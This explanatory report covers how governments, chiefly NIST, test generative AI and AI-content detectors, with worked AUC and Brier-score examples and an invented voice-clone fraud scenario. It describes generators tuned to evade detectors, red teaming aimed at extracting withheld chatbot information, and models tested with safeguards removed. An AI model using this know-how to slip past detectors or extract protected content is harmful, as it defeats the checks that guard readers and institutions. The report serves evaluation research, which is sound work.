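# Measuring generative AI for national security: text, images, video, code and deepfakes

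## The models, the tests and the basic measures

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, video, audio or computer code in response to a request. Most people use it through a chatbot or an image tool. The same models can write messages that readers think came from a real person, produce a fake video of a minister saying something the minister never said, or help an attacker find a flaw in a program. Governments want to know how well current models do these things and how well software can detect AI-generated content, so several now run or pay for tests.

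### Modalities, generators and detectors

A model's modality is the kind of output it produces, and it largely determines what a tester can check. A tester can run code to see whether it does what the specification asked. Text and photographs cannot be checked this way, so testers usually ask whether people or other software can tell them from real ones. They ask the same question about video and audio, and often another about identity, because many of the worrying examples imitate a particular person. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that shows a person or event falsely and realistically. Much synthetic media falls outside that definition, and a deepfake may be mostly genuine footage with one new face in it.

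A generator is a system that produces synthetic content. A detector is a system that scores how likely content is to be AI-generated or manipulated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, also calls detectors "discriminators".

To test a detector, the tester collects genuine and synthetic items of known origin and hides the labels. The detector gives each item a number, usually between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning "more likely AI". The tester then compares these numbers with the labels, which depend on what the tester has decided to count as synthetic. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of text detectors that counted only wholly machine-written text as synthetic and left out anything a person had drafted and a model had polished. The test did not assess whether a text was true,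 so a detector could do well by recognizing machine authorship without being able to recognize disinformation.

Testing a generator is less direct, because a person or a program must judge its output before it has a score. Testers can assess quality, such as whether a summary reflects its sources, and they can run the output through detectors to see how they respond. Iyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success against detectors. A generator may produce text that gets the same spread of detector scores as human writing, so that the detectors can do no better than guess. Or it may produce text that gets lower scores than human writing, so that the detectors mistake machine text for human text. They write that the ability to defeat skilled human or software detectors can matter for national security and public safety, especially when adversaries have the tools. An influence campaign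 or a fraud does not need especially good prose if its text gets past the filter in front of its targets.

The same set of detector scores therefore measures both generators and detectors, and a generator's score always depends on which detectors it is tested against. In the NIST pilot, some generators deceived most of the detectors, while some detectors caught the output of almost every generator. A claim that a model's text is "undetectable" means little unless the detectors are specified. Such a claim also goes out of date quickly. Developers often design a detector for particular generators, and it may do badly on an unfamiliar one. When a new detector appears, the makers of generators can adapt to it.

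### Who runs the tests

Much of the public material on method comes from NIST's GenAI program. When it announced the program, NIST (2024) said one goal was to help people determine whether a human or an AI had produced a given text, image, video or recording. Teams from universities, companies and government voluntarily submit generators or detectors, which NIST scores. It then uses the generators' output from one round to test the detectors in the next. In a webinar that July, NIST (2024) said it planned to test first whether content passes as human, then whether people believe it, and possibly later whether it is factually accurate. It also planned to compare the software with human writers and judges.

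The program has since expanded unevenly across modalities. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) extended the pilot to detectors of AI-generated images. The code pilot has no detectors; models write tests for elementary Python programs, according to its page on NIST's *GenAI* site. For 2026, NIST's *GenAI* page for the text track adds "prompters", teams that write instructions for other teams' generators to draw out either accurate or misleading text. NIST's *GenAI* page on deepfakes describes a test set built from synthetic faces. In October 2026, the program's main page listed the text and image-watermark tracks as ongoing and the image and audio tracks as upcoming. A watermark here is a mark that a system embeds in an image so that software can later identify where the image came from.

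| GenAI track | What it tests | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text pilot, 2024 | Generators that summarize news articles, and detectors of their summaries | Complete; results appeared in June 2025 |
| Code pilot | Models that write tests for Python programs | Two rounds complete, the later one in March 2026; workshop undated |
| Image pilot, 2025 | Detectors of AI-generated images | Plan issued in 2025 |
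| Text, 2026 | Whether text passes as human, and whether readers would believe it | Ongoing, with an October launch |
| Image watermark, 2026 | Embedding and detecting watermarks | Ongoing, with an October launch; detailed plan still to come |
| Image, 2026 | Generators and detectors | Upcoming |
| Audio, 2026 | Generators and detectors | Upcoming |
| Deepfakes, 2026 | Detectors, against manipulated images of synthetic people | No published schedule |

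The schedule for NIST's text track has slipped. In February, NIST (2026) expected to finish the last scored phase on October 30, 2026. By June, the schedule had a dry run in September and October but no dates for the scored phases. Anyone who needs NIST's measurements of current text generators will have to wait, and the pilot's baseline generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old.

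NIST is developing a separate deepfake program for forensic laboratories. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes guidelines and a practice kit that examiners can use to test a detection tool themselves before relying on it in casework.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests what frontier models (the most capable ones) can do, often before their public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators measure capability, because a refusal would show only that the safeguard worked that time, and an attacker might find a way around it. The agreements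 also allow testing in classified settings.

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its position was uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press account that the center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and that its research was no longer being published. Some critics feared political influence over its findings, while others thought that closeness to the White House might bring it prominence and money. The White House finalized a voluntary federal framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White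 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the center reached its recent conclusions, although anyone can examine GenAI's formulas and test designs.

Other bodies work on narrower parts of the problem. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid for much of the early work on detecting manipulated media through its Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics programs. It also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. The Department of Homeland Security tests remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are with a selfie and a photo of an identity document. A convincing fake face could fool such a check.

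In Britain, the Home Office has run a Deepfake Detection Challenge that invited companies and researchers to apply detection methods to problems the government faces. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the closest counterpart to CAISI and evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to figures published by ABC News.

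### Error rates and the ROC curve

A detector's score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold and flags everything above it. With synthetic items as the "positives", each decision then has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a synthetic item that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is a synthetic item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a genuine item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a genuine item that it leaves alone. Two rates follow:

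True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 synthetic and 100 genuine recordings and flags 80 of the synthetic ones and 5 of the genuine ones. Its true positive rate is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.05. The two rates need to be read together, because a detector that flags every recording has a perfect true positive rate.

Lowering the threshold either raises the true positive and false positive rates or leaves them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from early work on radar receivers, shows the trade-off between the two rates across all thresholds. To draw it, the analyst lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, calculates both rates at each step, and plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

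In an example with four texts, the detector gives the two written by an AI scores of 0.04 and 0.03, and the two written by people scores of 0.01 and 0.02.

| Flag everything above | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.035 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
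| 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises straight up the left edge of the plot and then runs along the top, so the area under the curve (AUC) is the entire square. This gives an AUC of 1, the best possible value.

AUC is also the chance that the detector gives a random synthetic item a higher score than a random genuine one, with ties counting as half. The four texts make four such pairs, and the AI text scores higher in all four, so the AUC is again 1. A detector that guesses gets about 0.5, and one that gets less than 0.5 tends to rank genuine items above synthetic ones. A generator that pushes a detector's AUC below 0.5 has misled it, but the generator's output can still be detected, because anyone who noticed an AUC of 0.1 could reverse the detector's scores and get 0.9. In its 2026 text plan, NIST also values an AUC near 0.5 more highly than a lower one when it assesses generators,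 but for a different reason, which is that text that looks "more human" than human writing has not really matched it.

AUC is popular because testers can compute it without choosing a threshold, and the draft forensic guidelines that NIST describes rely on it for that reason. But anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, and AUC averages over the whole curve, including regions where the detector would flag half of all genuine items, too many for anyone to use it. Testers therefore often add the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The NIST pilot fixed the false positive rate at 0.1, at which a detector still wrongly flags one genuine item in ten.

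### The Brier score

The four texts show another weakness of AUC, which is that it depends only on the order of the scores. The detector has a perfect AUC of 1, yet it catches none of the synthetic texts at a threshold of 0.5, the natural choice for anyone who reads the scores as probabilities. As Iyer and colleagues point out, the scores can all be close to 0 or all close to 1, and the AUC will still be 1 as long as every synthetic item scores higher than every real one.

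The detector lacks calibration. When a well-calibrated detector gives items a score of 0.8, about 80 percent of them are synthetic. The Brier score takes calibration into account by treating each detector score as a probability. It is the mean squared difference between these scores and the true values, which are 1 for synthetic items and 0 for genuine ones. A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the detector was completely confident in the wrong answer every time. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25, because the difference is always 0.5.

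NIST splits the score into two halves. BrierT (T for "targets") is the mean of (p − 1)² over the synthetic items, where p is the detector's score, and BrierN ("nontargets") is the mean of p² over the genuine ones. The overall score weights them by λ, the share of synthetic items in the population of interest:

Brier score = λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN

The weighting matters because the tester chooses the mix of AI and human content in a test set. The last test set in the NIST pilot held 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human ones, so a plain average would have given AI text 89 percent of the weight. Testers seldom know the real share of AI content, so they usually set λ at one half.

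For the two AI texts the gaps are 0.96 and 0.97, so BrierT is (0.9216 + 0.9409) / 2, or about 0.93. For the human texts BrierN is (0.0001 + 0.0004) / 2, or 0.00025. With equal weights the Brier score is about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from scoring every text 0.5. Adding 0.95 to all four scores leaves the AUC at 1 but moves the large errors to the human texts. BrierN rises to about 0.93, and both human texts are wrongly classified as AI-written at a threshold of 0.5.

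An operator with enough labeled examples could fix either detector by changing its threshold, to 0.025 in the original case. The new threshold works only if new material gets scores similar to those of earlier material, and an adversary may prevent this by using a different generator.

The overall Brier score can mislead too. If only 1 percent of the texts in a stream are by an AI (λ = 0.01), the original detector's score drops to about 0.0096, which looks close to perfect, although at a threshold of 0.5 the detector still misses every AI text. The failure shows up only in BrierT, which stays at 0.93.

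## Turning a security concern into something measurable

A detector's error rates, AUC and Brier score all depend on labeled items, and someone has to decide what the labels mean. Security concerns are rarely specific enough to settle this. For example, "AI will let criminals impersonate officials" doesn't specify which criminals, which officials or what loss, so no test result could count for or against it. Testers have to make several choices before they collect data, and a poor choice can go unnoticed because the test still produces a number.

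### From the concern to a decision

The tester begins by naming an actor, a target and a harm. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, sorts malicious uses into digital, physical and political security. A voice-cloning tool could be used for fraud, which the report places under digital security, or for election interference, which it places under political security. Suppose the actor is a fraud gang with a consumer cloning tool and recordings of a senior official's speeches. The target is the payments staff of the official's ministry, and the harm is a transfer to the gang's account. If the actor were instead a foreign intelligence service seeking a classified document, the test would need better attack tools and different staff as targets.

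The harm should be defined as a change that somebody could observe. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Carnegie Endowment workshop where investigators and researchers had to say exactly what change they feared, what events would show it had happened, and what else might explain those events. This worked fairly well for scams. Records of losses predate generative AI, which gives a baseline, and victims can often establish afterward whether the voice they heard was real. A general loss of trust in institutions is much harder to pin down, because it has many causes and researchers would first have to measure how much trust there was.

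The next step is to define the construct, the property that the test is meant to measure. "Ability to impersonate" could mean that a clone sounds like the official, that it gets past speaker-recognition software, that a colleague believes it, or that the colleague makes the payment. A clone could do well on one of these and badly on another, and the ministry cares most about whether the colleague makes the payment.

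The tester then needs a task that stands for the construct. Volunteers from similar offices could handle mock payments for a day and receive one call in a cloned voice among many genuine ones, since testers cannot trick real staff out of public money. NIST used similar stand-ins in its pilot program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). One task was to keep a chatbot from revealing television plot spoilers. The program's lead told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the spoilers stood in for private, proprietary, dangerous or classified information. Anyone can take part in such a test without a security clearance. However, a developer may have trained a model extensively to withhold weapons information but not television spoilers, so a leaked spoiler is weak evidence that the model would reveal sensitive information.

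A suitable metric for the ministry is the share of volunteers who send the money, compared with the share who do so when a human mimic calls. If the concern were speaker-recognition software, AUC would be a better choice.

Finally, before the first call, the ministry writes down how it will act on each possible result. It might require staff to call back on a known number if more than 5 percent of cloned-voice calls lead to a payment, keep its present rules if fewer than 1 percent do, and run a larger trial if the result falls in between. Without such a rule, officials can read almost any figure as support for what they already wanted. Writing the rule can also show that the trial is unnecessary, because the ministry would introduce callbacks whatever the result.

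NIST's draft guidance, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), follows a similar order, with a four-stage method that starts from an organization's objectives and builds the tests from them. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) welcomes the framework's flexibility but warns that an organization can complete a process without understanding the evaluation.

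### Ways a test can miss its target

Validity is how well evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity as the overall question and other kinds of validity as evidence for it, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats construct, content and external validity as parallel categories. The second approach is more useful for finding faults.

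A test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. A low error rate on a thousand factual questions, for example, would not show that a text model poses little risk of misinformation, because the same model may still write a convincing false story on request. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) splits the concept of misinformation into accuracy, believability and spread. Testers can judge accuracy from the model's output, but believability requires studies with people, and spread requires a study of the channels through which the text travels.

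A test has content validity if its tasks include all the important parts of the construct and leave out irrelevant ones. For example, most testers check a model's code by running it to see whether it works. Weidinger and colleagues describe how monitoring after release could reveal that the code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The original test would have missed legibility, so testers would need to add tests of whether people can read the code.

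External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings and systems. Suppose 80 percent of volunteers in a laboratory spot a deepfake video of a minister. They know the study is about fakes and have nothing else to do. A clerk who joins a poor-quality video call at the end of the day may do much worse. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on limited topics.

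Validity problems are common in AI testing generally. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. The developers of slightly less than half had reported no argument or evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing.

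### Evaluation as a science, and the case for quick tests

Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI needs a science of evaluation, in which researchers state their theories as testable hypotheses, use instruments that give consistent results and work beyond the original setting, and regularly refine both. In their view, the field instead has a stream of fixed benchmarks whose makers expect them to be obsolete within months.

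They take their examples from older fields. Drug developers test in stages before approval, and doctors and patients report side effects afterward. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for young males. Early thermometers gave inconsistent readings, and scientists learned about temperature itself by finding out why. The United States gained a permanent agency for road safety testing after a 1966 law. They conclude that AI needs measures of performance in real use, revisions to those measures based on what happens after release, and funding for institutions that can do both. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10 percent considered the wider context.

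The comparison with drugs and cars is weaker for security than for most other uses of AI. A fraud gang studies its target and adapts, unlike the wall in a crash test. Reporting after release also depends on victims noticing what happened, so the most convincing impersonations may never be recorded. Security testers therefore have to rely more on realistic attackers before release, and should expect their results to go out of date sooner.

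Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, say that every result should come with a stated uncertainty. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who include staff of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, point out in *Reality Check* that metrology already has methods for combining random and systematic errors into one estimate. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI testers seldom use these methods, which makes results hard to compare.

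Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers believe a cloned voice. Sampling error, which comes from testing only 100 people, is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, also lists measurement, elicitation, and variation among graders and in the model as sources of uncertainty. Another day of tuning the clone might have raised the figure to 40, and a second grader might have counted hesitant listeners differently. A margin of error that covers only sampling error is therefore too narrow, and a regulator who knows this has to leave a wide safety margin. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a practical reason to improve measurement, which is that smaller uncertainties would permit smaller safety margins.

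All of this takes time and money. When an official is short of both, an imperfect benchmark may still be better than a hunch. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks recognizes that organizations use them when time or resources are short, but cautions that they do not suit every need. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark can still be useful when it represents a broad capability poorly, provided the score responds to a meaningful change. For example, if a bank plays the same 200 cloned-voice clips to its phone-verification system before and after an update, a jump in the number accepted is worth knowing about, even if the clips barely resemble a real attack.

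This argument is a good reason to use quick tests as alarms but a poor reason to treat them as reassurance, because a hurried tester with weak prompts will get less out of a model than a patient attacker will. A high score on a quick test can justify running a slower one, but evaluators should keep investigating even if the score is low.

### Four kinds of test, and what ARIA found

In model testing, evaluators send a system a fixed set of prompts and score the replies. In red teaming, people try to make the system break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they might in ordinary life. Schwartz and colleagues recommend red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn how often they occur in regular use.

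NIST's ARIA pilot applied model testing, red teaming and field testing to the same systems. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications for three tasks. TV Spoilers stood in for protected information, Meal Planner for the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias, and Pathfinder, a travel planner, for confident falsehoods. In model testing, one scripted prompt was a request for the plot of the series *Friends* up to a certain episode. Red teamers tried to extract spoilers or make the chatbot withhold harmless facts, since NIST (2025) counted either as a violation. Field testers looked up shows, meals and trips that interested them, then filled in a questionnaire.

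Annotators labeled 508 dialogues, and NIST turned the labels and questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published detailed scores for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

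The rows aren't comparable because each covers a different application doing a different task. Within a row, the score depends heavily on the kind of test. The travel planner looked safest in model testing, but the meal planner looked riskiest there. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible reasons for the meal planner's gap between 6.30 and 2.80. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the scripted prompts may not have resembled the way people plan meals. The pilot cannot show which explanation is right, and the high model-testing scores came from small samples.

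The overall score is the highest of the three, which is cautious but means that one noisy test can determine the result. A plain average would have given the meal planner about 4.2. Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models because the scores do not yet account for uncertainty. Even the labels were uncertain. Before calibration, annotators judging whether a chatbot had violated its rules answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times.

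In ARIA, NIST matched its questions to the construct only after testing, but it says future evaluations could do this at the design stage. In September 2026, NIST issued a planning manual for evaluations of this type.

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps an attacker who already has other tools, which none of these tests measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the design, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how well they do. If 30 percent of would-be impersonators succeed with a voice-cloning model and 20 percent succeed with ordinary audio software, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A benchmark of the model alone could not measure this because it has no comparison group.

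Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to the same guidelines, the research organization RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The trials can also go wrong. Participants in the comparison group may secretly use AI. If three in ten of them did so in the example above, and succeeded as often as the AI group, the comparison group's success rate would rise to 23 percent and the measured uplift would shrink to 7 points. A developer may also update the model halfway through, so that early and late participants use different versions.

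### One impersonation, step by step

The different tests fit together if the tester treats an attack as a chain of events. For the call to the ministry, take these invented figures:

- The gang produces a usable clone: 0.9
- The call passes the ministry's checks, given a usable clone: 0.5
- The clerk believes the caller, given that the call passes: 0.3
- The clerk makes the payment, given belief: 0.2

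Multiplying them gives the chance that one attempt succeeds:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.027

Model testing can provide the first figure, and red teaming can provide the second. Measuring the last two requires observing people in conditions close to their normal work. An uplift trial would compare what the gang could achieve across the whole chain with the model and without it.

A perfect generator would raise the first figure to 1 but the result to only 0.030. A developer could truthfully report that its new model always produces a convincing voice, yet the ministry's risk from a single call would hardly have changed. Better checks would change that risk far more. If only one call in ten got through, the chance of success would fall to 0.0054.

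But attackers seldom stop at one call. As Janjeva and colleagues observe, a failed deepfake costs the attacker little. If the gang makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.935

or about 93.5 percent. Uncertainty in a single link carries through to this figure. If the true chance of belief lies anywhere between 0.15 and 0.45, the chance of at least one success lies between about 74 and 98 percent.

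The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds, but real attempts are linked. Suppose the 0.5 for passing the checks reflects uncertainty about whether the ministry's software stops every clone of this kind or none. One attempt still succeeds 2.7 percent of the time on average. But over 100 attempts, the gang almost certainly succeeds if the software can't detect its clones and certainly fails if it can, so the overall chance of success is about 50 percent. One attempt can also change the odds for later ones. A clerk who recognizes a fake may warn the whole office, which lowers the odds, while a gang that learns from each refusal raises them.

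Similarly, each figure multiplied within a single attempt has to describe only the calls that got through the previous step. The clones that pass the checks may be the most convincing, so a belief rate measured on all clones could be too low.

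## Testing whether generated text passes as human and is believed

In the ministry example, a cloned voice could get past the checks and still fail to convince the clerk. Similarly, a reader may think a person wrote a message but reject what it says, or accept what it says while knowing that a machine wrote it. Testers therefore use detectors to find out whether a text passes as human, and separate experiments with readers to find out whether it changes what people think or do.

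### NIST's text pilot

NIST's 2024 pilot tested only the authorship of news summaries. Each generator team received a topic and about 25 newswire articles, and its system had to produce a plain-text summary of no more than 250 words without human help. The instructions, which Iyer and colleagues reproduce, described the reader as a supervisory information analyst who needed the summary to make a decision. Detector teams received the summaries but not the articles, so they could not check the summaries against them. For comparison, NIST had four human summaries of each of the 45 topics.

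Six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. NIST used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the AI summaries for the first detector round. The generator teams then summarized 10 topics, and NIST added their summaries to the second round. Three of the six teams later summarized all 45 topics, and their summaries made up most of the AI text in the third round.

| Detector round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Detector teams | Sets of scores submitted | Detector win rate |
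|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6, plus a NIST baseline | 161 | 76% |

*NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025) is the source of the win rates. A detector won against a generator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT, the error on AI text, was below 0.25. The rule does not include BrierN, the error on human text. A detector that gave nearly every text a score of 0.99 could therefore win against every generator by ranking the texts slightly better than chance, even though it would also label nearly all human writing as AI-generated.

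The win rate suggests that detectors improved, and Iyer and colleagues also report that a larger share of AUC values lay close to 1 in each round than in the round before. Both comparisons are weakened by changes in the texts and the competitors. Five of the 11 teams had dropped out by the last round, and they may have been the weaker ones. Of the 1,683 summaries in the last test set, 530 had already appeared in the second, so the remaining teams had seen those texts and knew how well they had scored on that set. The detectors likely did improve, but the rise from 56 to 76 percent probably overstates how much.

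NIST's own baseline detector had the best result of the last round. Against one submission from a university team, it had an AUC of 1.0000, a BrierT of 0.0000 and a BrierN of 0.0003, so it was nearly perfect in both ranking and calibration. That generator was easy to detect, since five submissions from another detector team also had an AUC of 1 against it. (The published table of best pairings has its two submission-number columns swapped. According to the appendix, 186 is the generator's number and 327 is the detector's.)

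A detector's performance depended heavily on which generator it faced. One university team's detector had an AUC of 1.0000 against one generator and 0.4006 against another, where its BrierT was 0.9940. Both tests used the same human summaries, so the whole difference came from the AI text. Lee and Iyer conclude that detectors did well against all but a handful of generator submissions, but they warn that the results do not automatically apply to real uses, where the texts may be quite different. The pilot also scored generators on evasion, so a poor summary could succeed if it escaped detection.

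### An AUC of 0.0083

In the worst pairing, a company's detector had an AUC of 0.0083 and a BrierT of 0.9999 against a university team's generator. The generator's submission dated from the first generator round, so it held only 10 summaries. Comparing each with the 180 human summaries gives 1,800 pairs, and

0.0083 × 1,800 ≈ 15

The detector gave the AI summary the higher score in only about 15 of the 1,800 pairs, whereas random guessing would have done so in about 900. Even with only 10 summaries, luck is unlikely to explain this gap. The detector was almost certainly responding to a real difference between the AI and human summaries, but in the wrong direction.

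The texts evaded the detector but could still be distinguished from human writing. A BrierT of 0.9999 means that their scores were all close to 0, so they would have passed as human at any ordinary threshold. Yet reversing the scores would have given an AUC of 0.9917. An operator would need to know which generator an attacker was using before reversing them, because doing so would ruin the detector's results against any generator that it ranked correctly. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones might work without that knowledge, but it would probably produce more false positives.

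Lee and Iyer explain why a generator's developer might aim for low scores. A generator's AUC depends partly on which human texts the tester chose for comparison. A developer who can't control those texts can't reliably aim for an AUC of 0.5, but can try to push the AI text's scores as low as possible.

An AUC close to 0.5 can also mislead. Another detector from the same company had an AUC of 0.9972 against seven generator submissions and 0.4972 against four others. These figures fit a detector that scored almost every text 0 (human) or 1 (AI) and wrongly flagged one of the 180 human summaries. That error lowers the AUC by half of 1/180, from 1 to 0.9972 when the detector flags every AI summary, and from 0.5 to 0.4972 when it flags none of them and nearly all the texts tie at 0. Against the four submissions, the detector's BrierT was 1.0000 because it confidently scored every summary as human,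 whereas the AUC alone makes those summaries look indistinguishable from human writing.

One of those four was the submission with the AUC of 0.0083. So one detector could not distinguish the same 10 summaries from human writing, while another separated the two almost perfectly but with the scores reversed. An AUC near 0.5 shows only that a particular detector found no difference, and a better test would use many detectors that work in different ways.

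### Edited, co-written and non-native text

The pilot counted a text as AI only if a machine had written all of it. Detectors can do very well on that task. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, part of a series of text-forensics contests, reports results for several baseline detectors on its validation texts. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples had an AUC of 0.996. Binoculars, which uses language models to measure how predictable a text is and needs no labeled examples, had an AUC of 0.918. However, an adversary's texts may not resemble the training texts as closely as validation texts usually do.

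Many people now ask a model to improve their drafts, which makes detection harder. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes a test of how well a detector could distinguish 936 texts written entirely by a model from 936 human drafts and three AI-edited versions of each. The detector's AUC was 0.935 with the original drafts, 0.881 when the model had changed 20 to 40 percent of the draft, 0.823 at 40 to 60 percent and 0.777 at 60 to 80 percent. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the share of AI texts that the detector caught fell from 79 to 52 percent.

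The AI texts were the same throughout. The detector did worse because the edited drafts looked more like AI text, but the test counted them as human. If the testers had labeled heavily edited drafts as AI text, the same high scores would have counted as correct.

No detector works well for every choice of label. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares a simple classifier with two versions of EditLens, a detector designed with edited text in mind. The test used 1,000 texts of each kind, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

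| Texts to tell apart | Simple classifier | EditLens, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 93.4% | 92.8% and 98.7% |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 93.2% | 65.8% and 77.6% |
| Human and AI-edited | 69.8% | 87.8% and 93.1% |

All three do well on the task NIST set, but they differ sharply on edited text. The simple classifier tends to misclassify edited text as human, while EditLens tends to misclassify it as AI text. An agency looking for accounts that publish machine-written articles in bulk might prefer the simple classifier, because it is less likely to flag people who use AI to fix their grammar. An agency that requires its staff to disclose any use of AI would prefer EditLens.

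For *OpAI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, researchers revised human documents step by step, making nine versions of each with different shares of AI text. Detectors often had more trouble with the middle versions than with either the human original or the most heavily edited version. The type of edit, the subject area and the earlier revisions also affected the results.

Most tests of this kind simulate co-writing by having a model polish a finished human text or insert passages into it. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) objects that real co-writing is interactive: a person asks for a paragraph, rewrites half of it, and asks for another revision. The paper introduces a collection of such sessions with several models, including the prompts. Until more detectors are tested on material like this, their accuracy on simulated editing is weak evidence of how well they would work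 on an ordinary office document.

Some researchers no longer use a yes-or-no label for whether AI wrote a text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) classifies texts as human, low AI involvement, high AI involvement or fully AI. The classes depend on how the researchers prompted the model. For low involvement, they told it to rewrite one sentence at a time with minimal changes. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to find the AI-edited words themselves, because a single label for a document cannot show how much of each part a model has changed. Finding those words would help an investigator tell whether a model wrote the key claim in a document or only tidied its introduction.

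Editing by people can also change a detector's scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares detectors' scores on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing. False positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same human texts. After editing, some detectors gave higher scores and others lower. Detectors that rely on token statistics, meaning patterns in the words and word fragments that language models process, had high false positive rates and often became more likely to flag a text after editing. The paper concludes that detectors respond to the quality of the language as well as its origin. A security service that screens messages from abroad will see many by non-native writers, so it can't rely on a false positive rate from tests on English-language news.

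Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a text may not solve the security problem. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, describes official documents with invented or faulty sources, including a draft South African AI policy in which at least six of 67 academic citations were fabricated. George worries that threat assessments could contain similar errors that nobody catches in time, and also notes that false positives can unfairly damage reputations. A detector is poorly suited to finding such errors because it might flag an accurate report that a model had polished, and it would miss a false citation that a person had copied by hand. Checking the citations, which George recommends and software can partly automate, finds these errors directly.

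### The 2026 text challenge

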